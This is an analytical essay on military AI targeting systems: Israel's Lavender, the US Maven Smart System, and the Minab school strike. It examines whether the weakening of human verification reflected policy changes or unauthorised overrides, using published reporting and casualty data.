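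The orders strengthen the case that policy changed. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking militants and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that the strikes would harm no civilians. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and rarely ten or more. Late on 8 October, a second order allowed strikes to endanger up to a combined 500 civilians a day, and the leadership removed that limit two days later.

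The leadership later tightened the rules. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat to Israeli infantry. By late January, they needed it for nearly all such strikes.

These dates largely confirm what Abraham's sources had said eight months earlier about the limit of 15 or 20. They do not settle whether commanders also weighed each strike individually, as the IDF maintains, because an officer can do that within a fixed limit. A. said nobody did. The IDF told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but its methods had remained lawful.

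The military also lowered the standard of evidence. The Washington Post, citing two people familiar with the change, reports that staff had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but only one from the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at times staff had to confirm only that the target was male, which matches the testimony in +972.

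Officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking depended on the unit. In some units, officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, finding his name in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

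### How staff estimated civilian harm

A commander who is allowed to risk 20 civilians needs to know roughly how many are in the building. Israeli officers could find out by tracing the phones of the building's known residents one by one, but early in the war they often lacked the time and used a statistical model instead.

The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. Staff then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

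estimated occupants = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still present

The Washington Post describes a version for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, in which a light turned green if a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less. The building could then go to a commander for a decision.

On 16 November 2023 the military bombed a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City and said it had been aiming at a tunnel. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family had lived there. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the formula would have given 3.2 occupants, and the 20% occupancy rate would have turned the light green. Two surviving brothers told Kingsley that 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in for shelter, and that at least 42 of them died.

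The commander in such a case would still have made the decision, but based on a number that could be far too low. Starting in November, US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but internal assessments found that little changed for at least several weeks. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates but did not always do so.

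### Later reporting and research

Later work has confirmed that the military relied heavily on AI, but has added less about the checks. AP (2025) reviewed internal company information and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack. That figure does not show how much of the use involved targeting, or how long an analyst spent on a file. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, a criticism that would apply even if every analyst had followed the rules.

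*Black Box Warfare* found algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel. This seems to contradict the testimony, possibly because people who are cautious in an experiment behave differently in a unit where superiors demand more targets and have already approved the risk to civilians.

Among researchers, Kahn and colleagues challenge the +972 testimony most directly, in a footnote to their West Point study. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted, meaning Israel's established rules of engagement.

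Their only source for this is The Washington Post's investigation, which only partly supports them. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. That is much longer than B.'s 20 seconds, but B. was timing one check on junior targets, while the range covers both systems and possibly the whole vetting process. The same article contains the testimony about attacks carried out without corroboration. It confirms that the military lowered a standard and suggests that some staff then failed to meet the new one.

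### Policy change or override?

Because the military changed some rules and staff may have ignored others, the three-part test has to be applied to each rule separately.

Senior commanders changed policy when they raised the limit on civilian casualties. They had the authority to do so, issued a written order, and later lowered the limit. Their authority does not settle whether the order was lawful. The reduction from two pieces of human intelligence to one was probably also a policy change, although the public evidence includes neither a written order nor the name of whoever approved it.

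The disputed case is the step from one piece of corroboration to none. The IDF says its directives require an analyst to examine every target independently, which would meet the first condition of the test. If staff checked only whether a voice was male, they did not examine whether the man was a militant, which would meet the second. The disagreement is over the third condition, whether anyone with authority had changed the requirement.

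Several pieces of testimony suggest that workload made the check less thorough. B. recalled that staff checked more carefully at first and stopped doing so when they saw that Lavender was usually right. This fits practical drift, as do the differences between units, since a general order would presumably have produced a more uniform practice. Five officers told Kingsley that staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. One of Abraham's sources said that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

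There is also good evidence that the missing check was a command decision. Abraham's sources said that the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender after the sample check, and that staff then had to treat its output much like an order. One called accepting the statistical risk "the protocol". If a commander with authority over the directive approved this, the missing check was policy, even if B. experienced it as a habit. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. He also warned against jumping to conclusions.

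This testimony supports Kahn and colleagues better than the article they cite does, but it conflicts with the IDF's position. If the IDF is right that it never dropped the requirement for independent verification, the units that relied on Lavender alone were overriding its policy. If the units were following an approved procedure, the IDF's description of its policy is wrong or incomplete. A directive that the military kept mainly for show would be decoupling.

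The term "rules of engagement" also covers both how many civilians an attack may put at risk and how the target must be identified. Permission to risk 20 civilians when attacking a militant does not remove the duty to establish that he is a militant. A commander can accept a high civilian toll and still require two sources for the target's identity, so the order of 7 October cannot by itself explain why that check disappeared.

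The two explanations are connected, because the order also created much of the workload. In previous wars, officers had investigated a few dozen senior militants one at a time. The military leadership then made tens of thousands of junior militants eligible for attack, and most of the intelligence units looking for them had very little time. Commanders may have made the check almost impossible to perform without ever cancelling it. That would meet the test for override, and much of the responsibility would lie with whoever knew about the workload and demanded more targets anyway.

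On the public evidence, the military leadership chose to accept more civilian deaths and probably also weaker intelligence. The complete loss of corroboration in some units looks more like an override, unless the approval described in +972 covered it. A clearer example may be that air force staff were supposed to recheck estimates of civilian presence but sometimes did not. Nobody has reported an order cancelling that requirement, though it remains unclear whether it was in writing.

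### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful document would be the approval that Abraham's sources say was given about two weeks into the war. It should show who signed it, whether that person had the authority to amend the directive on verification, and whether it allowed staff to skip the independent examination or only to use Lavender to choose whom to investigate first. An investigator would also need the version of the directive in force that October, because the IDF's public description of it dates from the following April.

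If no such document exists, logs of checking times could help. A sudden fall across every unit would suggest an order, while a gradual, uneven fall would suggest that practice had drifted. Units could also have adopted a permissive order gradually, however. The IDF could support its claim by producing cases in which superiors overruled analysts who had relied on Lavender alone. If there were no such cases, that would suggest that superiors either knew about the practice and accepted it or were not checking for it.

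Anonymous witnesses can establish that a practice existed. Witnesses told three news organisations about strikes on people whom staff had identified through Lavender and then checked little or not at all. The accounts may not be fully independent, since some witnesses could have spoken to more than one outlet. They had reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. Some had become critical of the bombing, which may be why they came forward, but others defended the use of Lavender. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His account of the 20 seconds is more credible because he was not trying to discredit Lavender.

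These witnesses cannot say how common it was for units to rely on Lavender alone. Three officers who describe the practice could be describing three units or most of the army. An analyst knows how long he spent on a file and what his superior told him, but may not know whether a general had signed an order. When he calls something "the protocol", he could mean a written instruction or what everyone in the room did.

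*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The IDF told Kingsley that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. That panel could have compared the logs with the directives.

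## How US forces adopted the Maven Smart System

The US Maven Smart System has a fuller public record than Israel's targeting systems, because the Pentagon had to request money for it, sign contracts and run exercises with at least 21 companies. Most of the evidence on the Israeli systems comes from anonymous soldiers. The Maven record contains good evidence on who wanted the system and what they gained from it, but much less on how carefully analysts check what the software finds.

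### From drone video to artillery

In 2017 Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team, which became known as Project Maven, to bring AI into military operations. US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so the team began with software that could pick out people and objects in the footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, replaced it and has been the main industry partner since.

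Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, wanted more than faster video analysis. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, spoke to him every Friday for a year for her book *Project Maven* (2026). She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's fight was to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations". Cukor was an intelligence officer himself, and during the earlier wars he could not get regular information about roadside bombs because the records were not digital.

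The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), Cukor found a better partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice to crises around the world. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, led the corps's work on the software. In 2020, his commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps" (Army Times, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

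The corps developed the Maven Smart System in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the Pentagon. Later exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Every 90 days, developers revised the software and soldiers tried it out. Kurilla judged progress by how efficient targeting had become and did not hold the team to a fixed development plan. An efficient process can include careful checks, but it is much easier to measure time saved than mistakes prevented.

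Organisation theory predicts that staff will fit a new tool into their existing procedures, and this is largely what happened. Probasco found that the software's workflow matched the corps's standard processes and followed accepted Army doctrine, although the corps also used the exercises to change how it worked. When Kurilla became head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, he took elements of the approach with him. Manson told Hendrix that by 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven.

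### From a detection to a proposed strike

Users work from a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Staff had previously collected such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from different terminals. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

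After an analyst confirms the label on a yellow box, the software sends the file to the people who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. It can show each user different data, depending on their role and security clearance. C4ISRNET reports that the corps can now pass a target digitally in under a minute, not counting the time spent examining it.

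Large language models, which generate and interpret text, were added later. Users can upload documents and ask questions in ordinary language, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an assistant proposed courses of action and the analyst moved parts of the plan forward in the same window.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US forces had most of their surveillance trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press,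 but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly treated as a threat. The commander would not have had to decide whether to attack the vehicle if Maven had not detected it.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. By Cukor's figures, analysts spent 3% of their time on analysis, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Software that does most of the collecting could free several hours for checking, which may be how Maven could preserve rigour. But commanders decide whether the unit uses those hours for checking or for processing more targets.

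### The targeter and the triage trap

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later changed his mind. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, although he had little insight into why the software had flagged them.

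His experience resembles that of B., the Israeli officer who said that staff checked less once they saw that Lavender was usually right. Both men describe practical drift. But the targeter was accepting potential targets, a step before ordering a strike, and other staff may have vetted the files afterwards. The anecdote also omits how he responded to incorrect labels.

Other soldiers remained sceptical. Probasco reports that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. In one case soldiers traced the decline to a change in the weather and worked with the developers to correct it. This is good evidence that experience with a tool can teach people when to distrust it. However, these operators could see that something was wrong. An analyst has much less reason for doubt when the software draws a yellow box around a clinic on a clear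 day and labels it a warehouse.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the danger that the software filters out the other options before a commander sees them. More scepticism would not help with this. If five buildings might contain a missile launcher, for example, the software might send forward only the one with the highest score. The commander can approve that building or refuse it for good reasons, but cannot ask why the second building seemed less likely. President Kennedy was in a similar position in 1962, when Air Force planners offered him only a very large air strike.

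Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, draws his most concrete evidence from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras when a role-player from the other team left by a side exit, with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software failed to recognise him, so it moved that camera down its list, below more confident matches. When another sensor later suggested that he had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the ranking only because the original video and a second source were still available. Talbert offers this as an illustration, and the software was not Maven.

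One published feature of Maven makes Talbert's argument plausible. It ranks available aircraft and other assets, which helps the user decide how to strike, but not whether to strike or whether to look again first. Talbert also warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. His numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has published a count of the clicks in Maven.

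### Where the output figures come from

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can do what once took 2,000. It comes from Probasco, who interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended a development exercise. She writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, showed it could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in US history.

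This claim concerns exercises, where there is no enemy fire and a wrong target harms no one. "Performance" could mean the number of targets, the time from detection to strike, or the share of targets that were correct. Probasco chose not to publish details of a system still in use, so outsiders cannot tell which of these the corps matched. CSIS quotes her figure, and CSET, the Georgetown centre that published her report, repeated it in 2026, but neither independently confirms it.

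Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, and she counts dismissing a target as a decision as well as choosing one. Army Times describes the figure as the "ultimate goal". Because it is a goal rather than a measured output, it does not show that Maven produces 1,000 recommendations an hour, and the 1,000 decisions would not all be strikes.

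Other figures measure different things. In October 2021, O'Callaghan described a simulated fight in which AI reportedly cut decision-making time from as much as five hours to one and improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GZERO Media reports Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The two fivefold claims may share a source. The published versions do not define "process".

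US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS credits Maven with helping and says this was ten times what had been possible before, but Manson told Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily a result of AI. The number of aircraft and missiles in range also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day, and staff can prepare targets long before a war.

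### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula gives the average time available to examine each target:

minutes per target = staff × minutes on duty ÷ targets

If 20 people had to deal with 1,000 targets in an hour, each target would get 20 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 minutes of one person's time. If the targets arrived over a whole day, with 20 people always on duty, each would get 20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes. The table also covers the rate of 5,000 targets a day and a case in which only five of the 20 people examine targets.

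| Targets to examine | Person-minutes each, 20 reviewers on duty | Person-minutes each, 5 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 a day | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 a day | 5.8 | 1.4 |

These numbers are illustrative, and no US unit is known to have worked with them. A cell with 20 people always on duty needs about 60 people for three eight-hour shifts. The formula leaves out breaks, other duties, and any time analysts spent on a file before the war or at another headquarters, which could be weeks for a fixed target such as a warehouse. It also allows the same time for every target, although an analyst may dismiss a duplicate in seconds and spend an hour on a building next to a clinic. If two people have to check each target separately, each check can take only half as long.

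An average also hides busy periods. If half of a day's 1,000 targets arrived within two hours, 20 people would have 4.8 minutes for each of them (20 × 120 ÷ 500) and far longer for each of the rest.

The formula is more useful when a planner starts with the time each check takes. Suppose it takes ten minutes to open a recent image, compare it with the file and search the no-strike list. Twenty people could check 120 targets in an hour, and checking 1,000 in an hour would take about 167 people. A commander who wants 1,000 an hour from 20 people has to shorten the check, let software do part of it, or leave some targets out. If the commander demands that output without changing the written check, the staff will have to skip it, as Israeli analysts may have done.

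### Who gained

Posen's theory that armed services seek resources and independence fits much of Maven's history. Maven gave Army artillery staff the easy access to commercial and military satellite images that they had lacked. A news report quoted by Probasco called this "a Holy Grail for the Army". The 18th Airborne Corps depended less on other organisations for its targets, and it gained status as the place where the Navy, Air Force and Space Force came to try out the software.

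The programme's managers gained unusual freedom. They could set goals instead of detailed requirements, give two companies the same task, and drop a company whose product disappointed. Soldiers and engineers sat together throughout, which avoided some of the faults of the slow software process that Ding blames for the poor displays in Patriot and Aegis. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Cukor's old team had managed its contracts successfully, and criticised only how it documented its methods.

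Palantir began as one of many subcontractors and rose to share the lead role with ECS Federal, which had recruited the other subcontractors. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS estimates that the number grew from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 to about 80,000 a year later. These users have all learned to work with Palantir's interface, which makes the company harder to replace.

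The Pentagon also bought Maven licences as a "commercial item", according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York. Sellers of commercial items are exempt from certifying their costs, because competition for ordinary customers is supposed to keep prices down. Toh and Ayoub object that military versions need features that are rare on the open market, so officials have little to compare the price with.

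Probasco heard of companies that worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a contract, and she rejects the view that they were only in it for the money. But a company may also accept an early loss to win a position that makes money later, so it is hard to separate profit from other motives.

When Cukor turned Maven towards artillery, the intelligence community lost money that it had planned to spend on analysis. Probasco's interviewees described tension between the two groups. This matters for human control because intelligence staff normally vet targets. A platform that bypasses them to deliver data faster weakens their position, even though it does not abolish vetting.

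### A permanent budget line and fewer testers

In 2024 the corps's version of Maven still depended mostly on temporary, experimental funds, although the NGA's part already had a permanent place in the budget. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own budget line. He gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office 30 days to take over all oversight of the system, including the NGA's share. US forces had struck the school in Minab nine days before the memo, according to initial US findings.

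Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon intended to raise Maven spending to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it had first budgeted in 2024. The 2027 budget request then included $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. The request, which Congress can change, does not give Maven's share, according to CSIS.

Unlike a temporary project, a programme of record continues without renewal unless somebody stops it. Hudson, in an opinion article, contrasts this commitment with the lack of any equally clear public rule for slowing the system down after serious civilian harm. Feinberg justified the decision by citing Maven's role in a larger plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. In April 2025 the GAO had found that the Pentagon still had no framework for that plan or concrete goals for tracking its progress.

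Meanwhile, the Pentagon reduced its capacity to find faults. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of 268 weapons systems, and ended all its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub also report that the administration has sharply curtailed work across the Pentagon to reduce civilian harm. The number of civilian-harm posts lost is less clear.

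Both decisions came from officials with authority over the offices concerned, so they are policy changes, not overrides, but they make an override harder to detect. Testers in a separate office have a professional interest in finding faults, while the people who run a programme want it to succeed. The programme hired a company called MORSE to test Maven, and the soldiers' feedback is valuable, but a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, suggests that this may not be enough. The review found that the department lacked the staff and tools to check whether AI contractors followed its ethical principles, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

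US forces needed civilian-protection staff well before they had Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls that in October 2015, before Project Maven existed, a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people.

### Interests that slow adoption

Some members of the armed forces did not want the new software. When the corps first tried AI for artillery, one soldier said, "This s--- don't work" (Probasco censored the quotation). Officers who pushed the project through caused friction with colleagues who were used to slower consultation. CSET examined how such tools could spread to ammunition supply and air planning, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, which units often keep in their own spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Some of this is inconvenience rather than opposition, but keeping its own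 data also lets a unit control what headquarters can see.

Some AI companies have tried to limit how the military uses their products. Google left Maven because its employees objected. Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied Maven's language functions, in 2026 rejected contract terms allowing "any lawful use". It wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. A company's refusal can delay a programme, but the Pentagon can look for another supplier. Google agreed in 2026 to provide its technology on classified networks.

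Commanders have a strong reason to keep the power to order or refuse strikes, because it is a large part of their authority and they are responsible for the result under doctrine. Maven was designed to send requests up the existing chain of command, and Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Commanders' interest in keeping this power probably makes an openly autonomous system harder to introduce, but it does less to protect the analysts' checks. A commander may insist on giving final approval without knowing that the target file depends on one unexamined label.

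Commanders who want authority can also become impatient with outside checks. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, wanted more "flexibility" over strikes in Somalia and received it in 2017.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were fighting the militant group Al Shabaab. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars. Manson adds that mistakes there carried less operational risk.

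In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version of the investigation.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
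| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not claim that the AI caused the increase, and he names other possible causes.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. Before Maven, 64 strikes killed 25 civilians, or 0.39 per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so correspond to a higher toll per strike.

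The evidence that individual strikes became more likely to harm civilians is weak. The published fractions imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The count is uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier tally, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for just four of those years. Either his comparison includes weaker reports or Airwars has since revised its records. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a critique objecting that Airwars linked some strikes to the United States only through general references to "international partners". At the time of the earlier tally, US forces had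 accepted responsibility for only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

The rules for US strikes had changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Africa Command could now attack anyone it considered a member of Al Shabaab, whether or not the person posed a threat to the United States, and fewer outside agencies had to vet an attack. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

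Looser rules would explain everything in the table, because a wider definition of a target permits more strikes and a lower standard of certainty permits more strikes that harm civilians. Maven could also explain the increase in strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, and it could explain the increase in strikes that harmed civilians if its models were poor. Manson reports that the first generation of models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%, but Shabibi does not apply those figures to Somalia, where the developers had collected their training video.

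Strike counts under different presidents suggest that the rule change, rather than Maven alone, explains the rise in strikes. The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years, according to Common Dreams. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing The Guardian, gives 219 for Trump's first term, 51 for Joe Biden's four years and 190 since Trump's return. These counts use a different method from Airwars' and cannot be combined with the table. But strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, while Maven was spreading through the US commands. If Maven by itself drove up the number of strikes, that number should not have fallen so far. Maven may still have raised it whenever a president was willing to permit more strikes.

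Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the review linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

On this evidence, the increase in Somalia seems to have resulted mainly from a policy change that a general requested and a president made. Maven's contribution is unknown. A Palantir spokesperson repeated to Airwars the claim that Maven protected civilians. The figures do not support this claim, but they do not disprove it either, since the toll under the looser rules might have been higher without Maven.

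Shabibi's "before" period could usefully be split, because it includes about eight months, from April to November 2017, when US forces already had the looser rules but not Maven. If strikes and deaths jumped that spring and then levelled off, the rules would be the better explanation, whereas a second jump after December would strengthen the case for Maven. Airwars dates its records, so it could make this comparison. Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that did not would be better still, but researchers would need the US military's help. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson, when asked, said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

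## The strike on the school in Minab

Investigators know of one mistaken US target that passed through Maven. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. US records still labelled it an IRGC facility.

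The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran in September. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg's reporters that an accumulation of small failures, rather than any single decision, had caused the strike. They spoke anonymously, as did most of the other witnesses, and nobody outside the government has been able to compare their accounts with the inquiry's report.

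### The death toll

Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. US news organisations used that figure for months. One example is *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL in March. Michigan Public (2026), a US public radio station, reported at least 165 dead in the same month.

In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a lower final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the same total from Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescue workers. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and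 reconstructed their family trees, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

A death toll of 156 or 157 is the most credible, because the later counts agree closely and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the number. The number of children killed is slightly less certain, but the September investigation puts it at at least 123.

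### An unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might be the reason. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (Centcom), ordered a full inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom kept it.

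Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment for Minab. In this stage, which almost always follows a notable strike, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review, but other sources said both could have gone ahead at once. As a possible motive, they pointed to a DIA assessment from the previous year that had contradicted the president's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. If the sources are right, Centcom and the Pentagon avoided a routine review because the last one had embarrassed them.

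The Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's report in September. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December.

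The UN mission published an 18-page report concluding that US forces had breached their duty to take every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this breach "went beyond negligence", as the Los Angeles Times quotes it. Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The report does not bind any court or government, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

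### How the record went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the future school and the naval base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a Greek account of a CNN report (Sofokleous10, *CNN*, 2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

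In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. The New York Times had already reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database. The public record does not show who these reviewers were, what they were looking for, or whether they could see the 2019 remark.

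According to The New York Times, targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated for seven years. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the imagery did not show the school. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls were finished and the play markings were visible from above. If the seven-year figure is right, the imagery probably showed these features, and someone looking at it saw a military building because the file labelled it as one. A rule requiring newer imagery would have helped only if the analyst had also compared it with older pictures or looked at it without the label.

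### MIDB and MARS

The DIA runs the database that nobody corrected, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and people often type in entries by hand. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source on foreign installations, forces and population centres, and describes it as the national database for all target and no-strike lists.

Two checks that look independent therefore share a source. An officer who searched the no-strike list for the building in Minab would have relied on the same database that listed it as an IRGC facility. The search would have found no entry, giving the officer one more reason to think the target was valid.

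The Pentagon has known about the database's faults for years. In 2020 the GAO described its deficiencies as "long-standing" and said the database could not meet current needs. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), automates more of the work. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* examined the technical and operational risks of building MARS. The change is now years behind schedule. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, explains that the change is difficult partly because hundreds of other programs, some of them old, draw their data from MIDB, and engineers must test every link before they can switch it off. For now the two systems run side by side, with MIDB as the authoritative source.

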